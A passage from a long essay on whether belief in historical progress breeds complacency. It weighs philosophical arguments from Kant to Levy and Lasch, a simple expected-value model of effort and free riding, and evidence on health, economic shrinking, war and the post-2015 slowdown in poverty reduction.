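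Mendelssohn is an awkward example for Kant, though. He said that humanity as a whole does not progress, yet he worked tirelessly. Kant has to claim that Mendelssohn secretly believed in progress, but the simpler reading is that Mendelssohn did not need that belief to work hard.

Today's optimists make an empirical version of Kant's case: they think that knowing about past success gives people a reason to try, because it shows that trying works. In the essay *The world is much better; The world is awful; The world can be much better*, Max Roser argued that all three statements are true at once. Far fewer children die than in the past, millions still die every year, and the countries with the lowest death rates show that most of these deaths are avoidable. He concluded that anyone who wants more people to give their money and energy to improving the world should tell them that improvement is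 possible.

Hans Rosling answered the charge of complacency by comparing the world to a premature baby in an incubator. After a week her breathing and heart rate are better, but she is still in danger and has to stay there. Her condition can be bad and improving at the same time, and nobody would take the improvement as a reason to switch off the incubator. In *Factfulness* he called himself a possibilist rather than an optimist. He was more afraid of people who think that nothing has improved, because some of them conclude that nothing anyone has tried works and lose confidence in measures that do. Others turn to drastic remedies and damage what was working.

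Pinker makes the same point about the news, describing people who follow it closely, become fatalistic, and ask why they should vote or give to charity when another child will be starving next week. He also worries about prophecies of doom, since people who think civilisation is finished have no reason to give up anything to save it. He borrows the economist Paul Romer's distinction between complacent optimism, the feeling of a child waiting for presents, and conditional optimism, the feeling of a child who wants a treehouse and realises he could build one if he found some wood and nails and persuaded his friends to help.

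These replies show that believing in past progress is different from being complacent, but not that readers keep the two apart. The parents of the baby in the incubator can see the tubes and the nurses, but a line on a chart that falls smoothly for two centuries shows none of the people whose work brought it down. A reader can easily finish a book about progress that depends on effort and still expect progress to happen by itself. The claim that pessimism breeds fatalism has the same weakness, because it is also a guess about how other people will react. Many pessimists have worked extremely hard, including some who founded the environmental movement.

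### Hope without a forecast

Jacob Levy, a political theorist at McGill University, has been hearing Kant's argument from his colleagues for about ten years. He is writing a book on the view that injustice and being ruled by others are permanent parts of political life. In *The Perils of Believing in Progress* (2026), the first half of a lecture he gave at Cambridge in November 2025, he recounts that people keep calling this view debilitating and asking whether we don't *need* to believe that King was right about the arc of the moral universe. Levy noticed that only some of them thought King was right. The others doubt it, but most of them presumably still vote and argue for reforms, which is evidence against their objection.

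In the second half of *What Progress Narratives Gain Us, and What They Cost* (2026), Levy turns to Kant. Kant thought that to act, we have to believe in several things we cannot prove, including cause and effect, free will, God, the immortality of the soul and moral progress. Levy grants the first two. Nobody can reach for a cup without relying on cause and effect, and he cannot imagine going through a day without seeming to make choices. But many people now believe in neither God nor immortality and still make serious moral choices. Kant grouped progress with God and immortality because he thought good actions must not be in vain, so if people can do without those two beliefs, they can probably do without belief in progress.

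Levy thinks Kant was right about something more limited. Kant said armies must not send assassins and poisoners or slaughter prisoners, because enemies who do such things to each other can never make peace. Levy calls this rule "a demand of us" rather than a prediction. To obey it, a general has to regard peace as possible but doesn't have to expect it.

This seems right, and it leaves much of Kant's argument intact. A hospice nurse knows that all her patients will die, but she can still see a point in relieving their pain without any view about history, because the relief is worthwhile in itself. A campaigner for a law that might take eighty years to pass depends on people she will never meet for nearly everything she hopes to achieve, so she does have to believe that success is possible and that her work makes it a little likelier. But that is a belief in conditional progress, and she can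 hold it while thinking that she will probably fail.

Levy also argues that belief in progress itself does harm. He thinks that when people imagine injustice away, they tend to describe existing injustices in language that makes them seem legitimate, which makes the injustices harder to see without reducing them. He prefers the view of Augustine, who did not expect perfect justice on earth.

In *The True and Only Heaven* (1991), the American historian Christopher Lasch drew the distinction between optimism and hope that Levy's position needs. Lasch defined optimism as the expectation that the future will be better than the past. Hope, for him, is a trust in life and justice that survives disappointment and doesn't depend on that expectation. Hopeful people are prepared for the worst. Lasch thought that believers in progress see themselves as the party of hope but have little need for it,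 because they believe that history is on their side, and that they are therefore less able to act sensibly when things go wrong. King was one of his main examples of hope. Lasch argued that the civil rights movement in the South drew its strength from black churches whose members had never had much reason for optimism.

The distinction explains how King could reject inevitability and still be sure that the struggle was worthwhile. But Lasch's hope includes a conviction that wrongs will somehow be put right, which resembles Kant's belief in a morally ordered world. People who lack that conviction may find hope as difficult as optimism. Jacobin's *Utopia Is a Promise Worth Fighting For* (2026) recommends a similar but secular "hope without guarantees" that avoids both blind optimism and resignation.

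### What acting is worth

Much of the disagreement becomes clearer when the reasoning is written as a formula. Suppose that a person is deciding whether to work for some good outcome:

value of acting = (chance of success if we act − chance if we do not) × what is at stake − cost

Let the stake be worth 100 and the cost 10, in any unit. If the chance of success is 0.9 with effort and 0.6 without, effort adds 0.3. The value of acting is 0.3 × 100 − 10, or 20, so the effort is worth making. The results for some other beliefs are very different:

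| Belief | Chance if we act | Chance if we do not | Difference | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is likely but depends on effort | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Progress is inevitable | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | −9 |
| The cause is hopeless | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −9 |
| Failure is likely but effort helps | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 20 |

The believer in inevitability and the person without hope reach the same number, and both stay at home because neither thinks effort makes a difference. The standfirst of Levy's lecture makes the same point: few people will work for progress if it seems either impossible or inevitable. The mild optimist and the gloomy fighter in the last row also get the same result. Neither optimism nor pessimism is therefore better for effort in general, because what matters is the gap between the chance of success with effort and the chance without it. Extreme beliefs are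 dangerous because they leave little room for a gap. If someone thinks the chance of success without effort is already 0.95, effort can add at most 0.05.

Both sides can appeal to the same chart because its effect on effort depends on what readers think caused the trend. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of ending some disease is 0.5 with a campaign and 0.4 without one, and then sees a graph of the disease's long decline. If she concludes that campaigns work, she may raise the first number to 0.8, and the campaign's apparent benefit grows from 0.1 to 0.4. If she concludes that the disease is dying out by itself, she may raise the numbers to 0.9 and 0.85, and the apparent benefit shrinks to 0.05. She has become more optimistic in both cases. Roser and Pinker expect the first reaction and their critics expect the second, and the graph alone is consistent with both. A writer who wants the first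 reaction should probably say what people did at each point where the trend changed.

The size of the stake also matters. If the stake is 10,000 instead of 100, raising the chance of success by 0.01 is worth 100, so even someone very confident of success should give up 10 to make the effort. A citizen who thinks her country's democracy has a 98 per cent chance of surviving without her generation's help, and 99 per cent with it, still has a strong reason to help. People who are complacent about very large stakes must therefore be nearly certain of success or have failed to do the calculation.

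The formula also explains why believing that success is inevitable doesn't always make people lazy. Many revolutionary Marxists were convinced that capitalism would inevitably fall, yet they worked day and night to bring it down, and some died for the cause. One reason is that the chance of success depends on the deadline. Marx thought that a society could not skip the stages of its development but could shorten and lessen the birth pangs. Someone may be sure that equal rights will come within a century and also think that the chance of getting them within ten years is 0.7 with protest and 0.2 without. For people alive now, protest then raises the chance of success by 0.5, and King's quarrel with the Texan was over this difference. Another reason is that some people enjoy belonging to the winning side, so acting is only a small burden to them or even a benefit.

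Kant would have objected to treating duty as a calculation. He thought that people must do what is right whatever the chance of success, and he valued hope because it keeps them from giving up. The formula describes the reasoning of people who ask whether their effort is worth it, and the complacency argument is mostly about them. It does not describe people who act from duty, anger or loyalty.

### One citizen's share

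So far the formula has treated "we" as one person, but the effort usually comes from many people, each of whom supplies a tiny part of the difference. Suppose that a million citizens can together raise the chance of keeping a good public health service from 0.6 to 0.9, and that the service is worth $100,000 to each of them over a lifetime. If they all contribute equally, each citizen adds three ten-millionths to the chance of success, which is worth three cents to her. If going to a meeting takes an evening that she values at $20, she does better to stay at home, because she will have the health service anyway if the others succeed. Economists call this free riding, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) made it central to the study of politics.

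Her beliefs about progress hardly affect this. If she thinks the service will survive whatever people do, so that their joint effort adds only 0.01 to its chance of surviving, her share is worth a tenth of a cent. If she thinks their effort raises that chance from 0 to 1, her share is worth ten cents. Neither sum is enough to make her help, so a selfish citizen who understands history perfectly neglects upkeep just as much as one of Ortega's spoiled heirs.

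Most people are not entirely selfish, so belief in progress can affect what they do. If a citizen counts every other citizen's benefit as fully as her own, her contribution is worth $30,000 when joint effort adds 0.3 and $1,000 when it adds only 0.01. She should go to the meeting in either case. If she cares about each stranger only a thousandth as much as about herself, her contribution is worth about $30 to her if effort matters and about $1 if progress is nearly inevitable. Valuing her evening at $20, she goes in the first case and stays at home in the second. On these numbers, belief in inevitability changes the behaviour only of people who care about a stranger between roughly 1/1,500 and 1/50 as much as about themselves. People who care more than this go whatever they believe about progress, and people who care less stay at home.

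Prosperity can make free riding more tempting even if nobody believes in progress. People with fuller private lives give up more by spending an evening at a meeting, so they do less to maintain their institutions. The French-Swiss writer Benjamin Constant, who was active in politics after the French Revolution, saw that such people are inclined to leave governing to somebody else. The Aimworthy Project's *What Keeps a Society Free?* (2026), a podcast conversation with Levy, discusses this danger and argues that even a well-designed constitution depends on people who are willing to defend it.

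Societies deal with free riding mainly by taxing everyone and paying people to do the work, instead of relying on volunteers. Engineers who are paid to run the waterworks will do so whatever they believe about progress. The beliefs that matter most are then those of the people who set the budget. A finance minister who cuts the vaccination programme may raise the chance of an epidemic by several percentage points, so one complacent minister can do more harm than a hundred thousand complacent citizens. Voters can remove the minister, but each voter has little influence over that either.

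Complacency is hard to identify from the outside because different beliefs can lead to the same neglect. An institution may decay because people thought that it would last forever, that nothing could save it, or that someone else would look after it. A town can let its clinic close even though every resident knows what it is for.

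## Whether the improvement was steady

Human welfare probably showed no lasting rise before about 1800. Since then there have been interruptions lasting decades, and another may have begun around 2015. People who expect progress to continue whatever they do usually assume that it has been steady. If welfare had risen a little in every generation for thousands of years, under good governments and bad, they could fairly suspect that the rise depended little on what anyone did.

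### Before industry

People began farming about 12,000 years ago. The skeletons of early farmers suggest that the change made many of them less healthy, though it looks like progress in any history that leads up to cities and writing. When hunger or illness interrupts a child's growth, grooves form in the tooth enamel. Anaemia can make the skull porous, some infections scar the shins, and the length of the thigh bone gives a fair estimate of height. Archaeologists can therefore compare the health of people who lived in the same place before and after farming began.

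At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, people turned to intensive maize farming around 1150. George Armelagos and other anthropologists found that enamel defects then became nearly 50 per cent more common, signs of anaemia four times as common and signs of infection three times as common. They estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19. In 1984 Armelagos and Mark Cohen published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a collection of studies from about twenty regions, most of which found a similar decline.

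In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), James Wood and three colleagues argued that such bones could mean the opposite. A weak child who catches an infection may die within days and leave a clean skeleton, while a stronger child lives long enough to develop the scars. A cemetery full of scarred bones may therefore hold the healthier population. The drop in life expectancy is also doubtful, because farmers usually had more babies than hunter-gatherers. Where more babies are born, a larger share of the people in a cemetery will have died young, even if each baby's chances of survival are the same.

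Height avoids some of these problems, although genes affect it too. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) estimated the heights of 167 ancient Europeans from their bones and compared them with the heights their DNA predicted. After accounting for this genetic prediction, early farmers were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, and Europeans did not regain most of that height until the Iron Age. When the researchers adjusted more fully for ancestry, the gap fell to 2.8 centimetres, which could be chance in a sample of this size. Farming probably harmed people's health at first, but nobody knows by how much.

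Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten (2005) collected more than 9,000 height measurements spanning two thousand years in Europe and found almost no progress before 1800. Heights did rise in the fifth and sixth centuries, a period that a political history of Europe would describe as a catastrophe because Roman rule in the west was collapsing. This may be because there were fewer people to share the land.

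Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, surveyed this kind of evidence in 2021 on his blog, *Cold Takes*. In one post, *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era? (Ehhhh)*, he gave no firm answer. On most measures he found little data and no clear trend before industrialisation, but a very large improvement since. He did not think that farming had ended a golden age, though, because hunter-gatherers seem to have lost many of their children, died violently quite often and treated women badly.

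Thin records could easily miss gains or losses that lasted for centuries, so the lack of a visible trend doesn't show that welfare stayed flat. But if Karnofsky is roughly right, nearly all the measurable improvement has happened in less than 2 per cent of the time since people began to farm.

### Good years and bad years

Skeletons cannot show what happened from one year to the next. Estimates of GDP per person can, and for a few European countries they now go back to the thirteenth century. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, used them to ask whether countries became rich by growing faster in good years or by having fewer and milder bad ones. They call a fall in GDP per person from one year to the next shrinking, and they start from a formula that is true by definition:

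long-run growth = (share of growing years × average growth in them) + (share of shrinking years × average growth in them)

An economy can grow faster in the long run by shrinking less often and less sharply, even if it grows more slowly in good years. An economy that grows by 4 per cent in two years out of three and shrinks by 3 per cent in the third has long-run growth of about 1.7 per cent a year (2.7 − 1.0). If it instead grows by only 3 per cent in good years, but shrinks by 1 per cent just one year in ten, its long-run growth rises to 2.6 per cent (2.7 − 0.1).

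Something very like this happened in 18 rich countries, 14 of them in Europe and the others the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The figures come from Broadberry and Wallis, and because they are averages over countries, the columns do not multiply out exactly:

| | 1820–1870 | 1870–1910 | 1910–1950 | 1950–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of years growing (%) | 66 | 67 | 65 | 88 |
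| Average growth in growing years (%) | 3.88 | 3.16 | 5.20 | 3.06 |
| Average growth in shrinking years (%) | −3.04 | −2.30 | −6.10 | −1.23 |
| Contribution of growing | 2.47 | 2.10 | 3.33 | 2.72 |
| Contribution of shrinking | −1.08 | −0.79 | −2.09 | −0.16 |
| Long-run growth (% a year) | 1.40 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 2.55 |

Between the first period and the last, long-run growth rose by 1.15 percentage points. The contribution of growing rose by 0.25 points, about a fifth of the total, and the contribution of shrinking by 0.92 points, about four-fifths. Growth in good years slowed from 3.88 to 3.06 per cent, so the contribution of growing rose only because there were more good years. If these countries had kept the bad years of 1820–1870 and changed only their growth in good ones, their long-run growth would have fallen to about 1 per cent.

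The period from 1910 to 1950 had the fastest growth in good years but the slowest growth over the long run. Two world wars and the Great Depression caused enormous falls in output, and much of the growth that followed was recovery. An economy that loses a fifth of its output has to grow by a quarter to get back to where it was.

Britain's growth during the Industrial Revolution also rose mainly because bad years became milder. GDP per person grew by 0.15 per cent a year in 1700–1750 and by 0.43 per cent in 1750–1800, the half-century of the spinning jenny and James Watt's steam engine. Between the two periods, average growth in the years when GDP per person rose slowed from 2.85 to 2.47 per cent, and such years were hardly more frequent. In the years when it fell, the average drop shrank from 2.78 to 1.98 per cent. Over a longer period, Italy had more booms lasting at least three years than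 Britain or the Netherlands, but it also had more slumps and gained little or nothing overall.

Bad years also explain much of the gap between rich and poor countries since 1950. Broadberry and Wallis compared countries with incomes above $20,000 a person in 2000 with those below $2,000. Between 1950 and 2011, the richest countries grew in 84 per cent of years and the poorest in 63 per cent. The poorest grew slightly faster than the richest in the years they grew, but in the years they shrank they lost more than 4 per cent on average, against 2.3 per cent for the richest. Over the whole period, incomes grew by 2.83 per cent a year in the richest countries and 0.85 per cent in the poorest, and shrinking accounts for 64 per cent of that difference. Over sixty years, a country growing at the first rate becomes roughly five times as rich, and one growing at the second becomes about two-thirds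 richer. But Broadberry and Wallis sorted the countries by income near the end of the period, so a country that had shrunk often was more likely to land in the poorest group. The comparison shows how countries stayed or became poor, but it doesn't show that a country that starts out poor must keep having bad years.

Modern growth may look steadier partly because the statistics are better. If an economy grows by 1 per cent every year, but historians' estimates of its output are alternately 2 per cent too high and 2 per cent too low, it will appear to grow by about 5 per cent one year and shrink by 3 per cent the next. The estimates will get its long-run growth right but wrongly show it shrinking in half of all years. Estimates for 1820 are surely noisier than those for 2000, and the economist Christina Romer argued in 1986 that better data explained much of why the American economy seemed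 steadier after the Second World War. Such errors inflate the contributions of growing and shrinking by equal amounts, so the true share of the improvement that came from shrinking less is probably below four-fifths. They can hardly account for the slumps of 1910–1950, for which there is plenty of other evidence.

If Broadberry and Wallis are even partly right, much of economic progress consists of avoiding recessions and collapses. This kind of progress is easy to overlook, because people remember the arrival of the railway more readily than a year in which the harvest and the banks could have failed but did not. Broadberry and Wallis attribute the decline in shrinking mainly to more stable institutions, but they think it is too soon to tell whether the new pattern will last. The older pattern of fast growth, deep slumps and little lasting gain persisted for about 10,000 years, while the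 newer one appeared only after 1700 and in a handful of societies. They also note that shrinking returned "with a vengeance" after 2008.

### British wages in early industrialisation

Even when an economy grows, most people in it may gain very little for a long time. In a 2009 article, Robert Allen compared British workers' output with their wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by another 90 per cent and wages by 123 per cent. Allen called the earlier period of slow wage growth Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's factory workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending.

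Allen explained the lag by a shortage of capital. The new machines and the cities around them needed heavy investment, and most of the saving in Britain came from people who lived on profits and rents. While capital was scarce, its owners could claim most of the gains from the new technology, and the share of profits in national income rose. They reinvested much of what they earned, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital per worker for wages to rise along with output.

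The size of the lag depends on the price index used to work out what wages could buy, and the economic historian Gregory Clark found considerably faster gains than those in the series Allen used. But the fall in British heights also suggests these were hard decades, as do death rates. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy in the large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, as people crowded into towns without sewers.

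A rise of 12 per cent in sixty years is less than 0.2 per cent a year, too little for a labourer to notice over a working life. Macaulay wrote at the end of the pause and compared his own time with 1685, so he could not see the pause in his figures. He was right that labourers earned more than their ancestors had, but a weaver in 1840 would have been nearly right to complain that neither he nor his father had gained from industry.

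### Whether war has declined

War is the hardest part of the record to judge, because a single war can kill more people than all the others in the same century. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that almost every kind of violence has declined over the long run. He estimated that about 15 per cent of people in societies without governments died violently, on average, compared with about 3 per cent of people in the twentieth century, even counting genocides and man-made famines. He added that after 1945 nobody used a nuclear weapon, the great powers almost entirely stopped fighting one another, and states seldom seized territory by conquest.

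Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) mentions that anthropologists have disputed Pinker's claims. They object, among other things, that the burial sites behind the figure of 15 per cent include some unusually violent ones. His figures for early states are also doubtful. He adjusted old death tolls for the smaller populations of their time, which made the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China the worst atrocity in history, with 36 million dead, or about a sixth of the world's population. That total comes from comparing Chinese censuses before and after the rebellion, but much of the missing population was probably alive in places where the weakened government could no longer count people.

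The long peace since 1945 rests on better records, but there the difficulty is statistical. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. Above a certain size, their death tolls follow a power law:

chance that a war kills at least *x* soldiers ∝ *x*^−0.53

A war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. Most human traits vary far less. No adult is ten times as tall as another, so a few hundred people are enough to get a good estimate of average height. The average death toll in a sample of wars depends mainly on whether the sample includes one of the deadliest, and several decades without such a war are weak evidence about how often they happen.

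Clauset classified the deadliest quarter of these wars as large. There were 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years, and ten of them began after 1913. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, about one every thirteen years. Chance could explain this decline. When Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, they often contained stretches as violent as 1914–1939 and others as quiet as the decades after it. He calculated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before chance became an implausible explanation.

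If wars killing at least ten million people break out at random, once a century on average, the chance of seeing none in the 81 years since 1945 is about 44 per cent. If humanity had halved the risk in 1945, the chance would be 67 per cent, and if it had abolished such wars altogether, 100 per cent. The absence of such wars since 1945 is therefore only a little more than twice as likely if they are over as it is if the risk has not changed.

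In a 2016 study of wars over the past two thousand years, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb found that the largest occurred roughly once a century, with no trend in the gaps between them. They varied the recorded death tolls to allow for unreliable chroniclers. They also argued that the average death toll of past wars understates the danger, because the worst possible war has not happened yet.

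In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often states used force relative to their opportunities to do so, because most pairs of countries, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have no realistic chance of fighting each other. The rate did not fall steadily over two centuries, although it dropped after the Cold War. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

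The failure of Pinker's critics to find a trend does not show that the risk of war is the same as before, because a test that needs two centuries of peace to detect an improvement would miss a real one until then. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) used the same data on 95 wars but modelled the whole range of their sizes, instead of concentrating on the largest. They found that wars probably became less deadly from about 1950. Death tolls alone cannot settle the matter, so much depends on whether the causes Pinker proposed, such as trade and a growing distaste for war, are real and still operate. Nuclear weapons make this especially hard to judge. They may have made war between great powers rarer but the worst possible war far deadlier, in which case peace could become more common while the expected number of deaths rose.

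*Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that researchers at Uppsala University recorded 65 active conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, the most since the series begins in 1946. Conflicts between states doubled from four to eight. The Peace Research Institute Oslo put the number of people killed at 245,000, up from 188,000 in 2024 and the third-highest total since 1989, while *Conflict trends* gives more than 255,000. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the war in Gaza and the violence in Sudan caused most of the deaths. *UCDP* (Gunnarsson, 2026) reports that deliberate attacks on civilians killed around 76,500 people, more than five times as many as the year before and the most since 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide. Fighting between groups such as drug cartels killed 14,500, the fewest since 2013.

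These figures weaken Pinker's claim that states had nearly stopped fighting one another, but they do not show that the world is as violent as it was before 1945. A count of conflicts gives a brief border clash the same weight as the invasion of Ukraine, and far more states exist now than in 1946. In 2025 organised violence killed about 3 people in every 100,000. The Second World War killed roughly 400 in every 100,000 each year, though that figure includes deaths from hunger and disease, which the Uppsala count leaves out. Clauset's argument also implies that a few violent years are no better evidence of a lasting change than a few quiet decades.

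### The slowdown since 2015

Child mortality has fallen much more steadily than war has, but its rate of decline has slowed by more than 60 per cent since 2015, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). In 2024, 4.9 million children died, around a million more than if mortality had kept falling as fast as it did between 2000 and 2015.

Progress has slowed partly because the easier gains have already been made. Newborns now account for nearly half of deaths before the age of five, and premature birth is harder to deal with than measles. But infectious diseases still cause 54 per cent of under-five deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, against 9 per cent in Europe and northern America, and most of the remaining deaths are preventable at low cost. Progress against malaria slowed after steep declines up to 2015, partly because of drug resistance and mosquitoes spreading into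 new areas. War is also a factor, since children born in fragile or conflict-affected countries are nearly three times as likely to die before the age of five as other children. The aid cuts of 2025 cannot have started the slowdown, which began about ten years earlier.

Each new round of United Nations estimates revises the whole series using new surveys and population counts. The 2026 round gives slightly higher numbers of deaths than the previous one, although both show deaths falling over time. Anyone who compares this year's headline figure with last year's could therefore mistake the revision for an increase in deaths.

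Progress against extreme poverty has slowed even more. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the share of people living on less than $3 a day at one in ten, the same as in 2019, and calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor if the pace of 2000–13 had continued. Announcing its new atlas of development in May, the World Bank (2026) gave a smaller figure, 150 million, presumably because it measured the earlier pace differently. It also called overall progress the weakest in 75 years. A United Nations index of deprivations such as hunger, missed schooling and unsafe water rose in 2026 for the first time since its creation in 2010, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). It now counts 1.2 billion people as poor, 51.5 million more than a year earlier, partly because the population grew.

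Max Roser, despite his optimism, expects progress against extreme poverty to end. In Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025), he reported a projection in which the number of extremely poor people falls from 831 million in 2025 to 793 million in 2030 and then starts to rise. In 1990 most of the world's poorest people lived in countries whose economies were about to grow very fast, above all China, India and Indonesia. Today most of the poorest live in countries whose economies have hardly grown for decades. Income per person in Madagascar, for example, is about the same as in 1950.

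World Bank researchers made the projection in three steps:

1. They took the spread of incomes in each country from its latest household survey.
2. Up to 2030, they raised or lowered all incomes in line with forecasts of economic growth from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. From 2031 they assumed that each country would grow at its average rate for 2015–2024.
3. They assumed that inequality within each country would not change, and counted the people below $3 a day.

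The second step matters most. The decade from 2015 to 2024 included a pandemic, so it may be a poor guide to the 2030s. But the forecasts for the years before 2030 could equally be too optimistic. When the World Bank applied the past decade's growth rates to those years too, it projected that both the number and the share of extremely poor people would be higher in 2030 than in 2026.

The world's poverty rate can rise even if it falls in every country. According to the World Bank, population is growing by nearly 2.5 per cent a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, and by 0.5 per cent elsewhere. If two countries have 100 million people each, one with a poverty rate of 50 per cent and the other with no poverty, their combined rate is 25 per cent. After 25 years at those growth rates, the first country has 185 million people and the second 113 million. If the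 first has cut its poverty rate to 45 per cent, the combined rate is 28 per cent, and the number of poor people has grown from 50 million to 83 million.

Between 1980 and 2019, at least 85 per cent of the world's poor lived in countries that had reduced poverty over the previous decade, but now more than half live in countries where poverty has increased.

The projected fall before 2030 is 38 million people, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. The World Bank regularly revises its estimate for a single past year by more than half that amount. In one update it raised its figure for 2024 by about 22 million, after it obtained new data from Nigeria and changed its method for countries without surveys. In September 2026 it lowered the 2024 figure by 22.5 million, mainly because of a new survey in South Asia. Roser's article gives 831 million for 2025 in the main text and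 808 million in a note.

Population figures are even less certain, because several of the poorest countries have not held a census for a long time. Nigeria last held one in 2006, and the Democratic Republic of Congo has not held one since the 1980s. Ethiopia's statistical service put the country's population at 109 million in 2024, while the World Bank uses 132 million. If Nigeria had 50 million fewer people than in the official figures, and two-fifths of those 50 million had been counted as poor, the world would have 20 million fewer poor people than estimated. Nigerians would also be better off on average than estimated, since fewer people would share the same output. That difference is probably smaller than it looks, because statisticians derive some of their output estimates from population figures.

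Such errors affect the estimated number of poor people more than the direction of the trend. If Nigeria's population is overstated by the same percentage every year, the rise after 2030 gets smaller but does not disappear. It could disappear if forecasters have overestimated population growth, which they may have. By one estimate, the average number of births per Nigerian woman fell from 5.8 in 2016 to 4.6 in 2021. Fewer births would make little difference by 2030 but a considerable one by 2050.

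Roser stresses that the projection is not a prediction, since many countries have broken out of long stagnation before. The World Bank calculates that if countries continue on their current paths, about 15 per cent of the world will be extremely poor in 2050, an increase of more than 600 million people. If they all reduced poverty as fast as South Korea once did, the share would be 1.2 per cent.

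## What produced the improvement and whether it needs upkeep

South Korea and Madagascar were about equally poor in 1960, and the same medicines and machines existed for both, but only South Korea grew rich. The reason matters to the complacency argument, because complacency would do little harm if progress came from a stock of discoveries that nobody can lose. It is a risk only if progress depends on things people can neglect. Economists and historians have proposed several causes, and each implies a different kind of upkeep.

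### Stable political rules

Broadberry and Wallis traced most of the improvement in long-run growth to fewer and milder bad years. They considered four possible reasons for this change and found that none explained much of it. The decline of farming, with its frequent harvest failures, made little difference. When they recalculated British growth in 1270–1348 with farming at its much smaller share of 1841, growth rose only from 0.16 to 0.18 per cent a year. Faster technical progress should have made good years better as well as bad years milder, but growth in good years slowed. Population change didn't fit either, because England's population grew rapidly after 1750, which by Malthus's reasoning should have lowered incomes. As for government policy, studies of British budgets between 1945 and 1974 found that attempts to smooth the economy had made it less stable.

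That left politics. In a database of national leaders from 1875 to 2015, the 18 rich countries had 844 governments. Only 2 per cent of these took power through a coup, a civil war or some other break with the rules, and 4 per cent lost it that way. Of the 2,565 governments in the rest of the world, 23 per cent took power that way and 25 per cent lost it that way.

The link between calm politics and steady growth is weaker than these figures suggest. A slump can bring down a government, so slumps probably cause some of the political upheaval. When Broadberry and Wallis sorted countries into eight groups by income, political upheavals became rarer from the third group to the seventh, but years in which the economy shrank stayed about as common. Only the richest group had both calm politics and few years of shrinking.

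In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argued that powerful people in most societies keep the peace by sharing out privileges, such as the right to trade, that they would lose by fighting. Such a bargain depends on who the parties are, so it can break down when one of them dies or grows stronger. A few societies replaced these privileges with rules that apply to anyone who meets the conditions. Founding a large company in England once took a royal charter or an act of Parliament, but from 1844 anyone who filed the right papers could do it. Business owners have less reason to fight over who governs when they don't need friends in government.

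On this account, upkeep costs little money. It requires judges and officials to keep applying the same rules to the government's opponents, and politicians to leave office when they lose elections. Broadberry and Wallis admit they don't know which parts of democracy produce stability. About three-quarters of the world's countries now hold elections of some kind, and many are still poor.

### Broad participation

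The work that won Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson the 2024 economics Nobel found that freer and more open societies are more likely to prosper, according to the Irish Examiner's *Nobel economics prize goes to trio for innovation-driven economic growth studies* (2025). The three laureates contrast inclusive institutions, which let most people own property, start businesses and influence the government, with extractive institutions, which let a small group live off everyone else.

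The obvious difficulty is that rich countries can better afford good courts and honest officials. In a 2001 article the three tried to get round this with a piece of colonial history:

1. Where Europeans survived, they settled in large numbers and demanded secure property and limits on government. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, they mostly set up posts to extract gold, rubber or slaves.
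2. The institutions they founded outlasted colonial rule.
3. The death rates of soldiers and settlers long ago should not affect incomes today in any other way. So if the former colonies with the highest death rates are now the poorest, institutions are probably the reason.

"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" (2001) estimated that the difference in institutions between Nigeria and Chile was enough to make Chile about seven times as rich as Nigeria. Chile was actually about eleven times as rich.

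The economist David Albouy showed in 2012 that 36 of the 64 countries in the study had death rates borrowed from other countries. The data also mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who died in great numbers. Once he corrected for these problems, the relationship became too weak to rely on. Acemoglu and his colleagues replied that it holds if one limits the influence of the most extreme death rates. Edward Glaeser and three colleagues had raised an objection in 2004 that better data would not remove. They argued that settlers also brought schooling, so the same pattern could mean that education made their colonies rich.

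The sevenfold estimate therefore deserves little confidence. A later study by Acemoglu, Robinson and two others is more convincing because it followed countries before and after they became democracies. Over the next 25 years, their GDP per person rose about 20 per cent more than it otherwise would have. That is a worthwhile gain, but it could explain only a small part of the gap between Chile and Nigeria. If participation is the cause, sustaining the improvement requires ordinary people to keep enough votes, money and organisation to stop a small group from taking over.

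### Useful knowledge and the freedom to displace

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, received half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for explaining why growth after 1800 lasted when earlier bursts had faded. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), he divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something, as in a recipe or a drawing, and propositional knowledge is knowing why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen had a lot of prescriptive knowledge but little propositional knowledge, so they could not tell promising ideas from hopeless ones and wasted effort on perpetual motion and on turning metals into gold.

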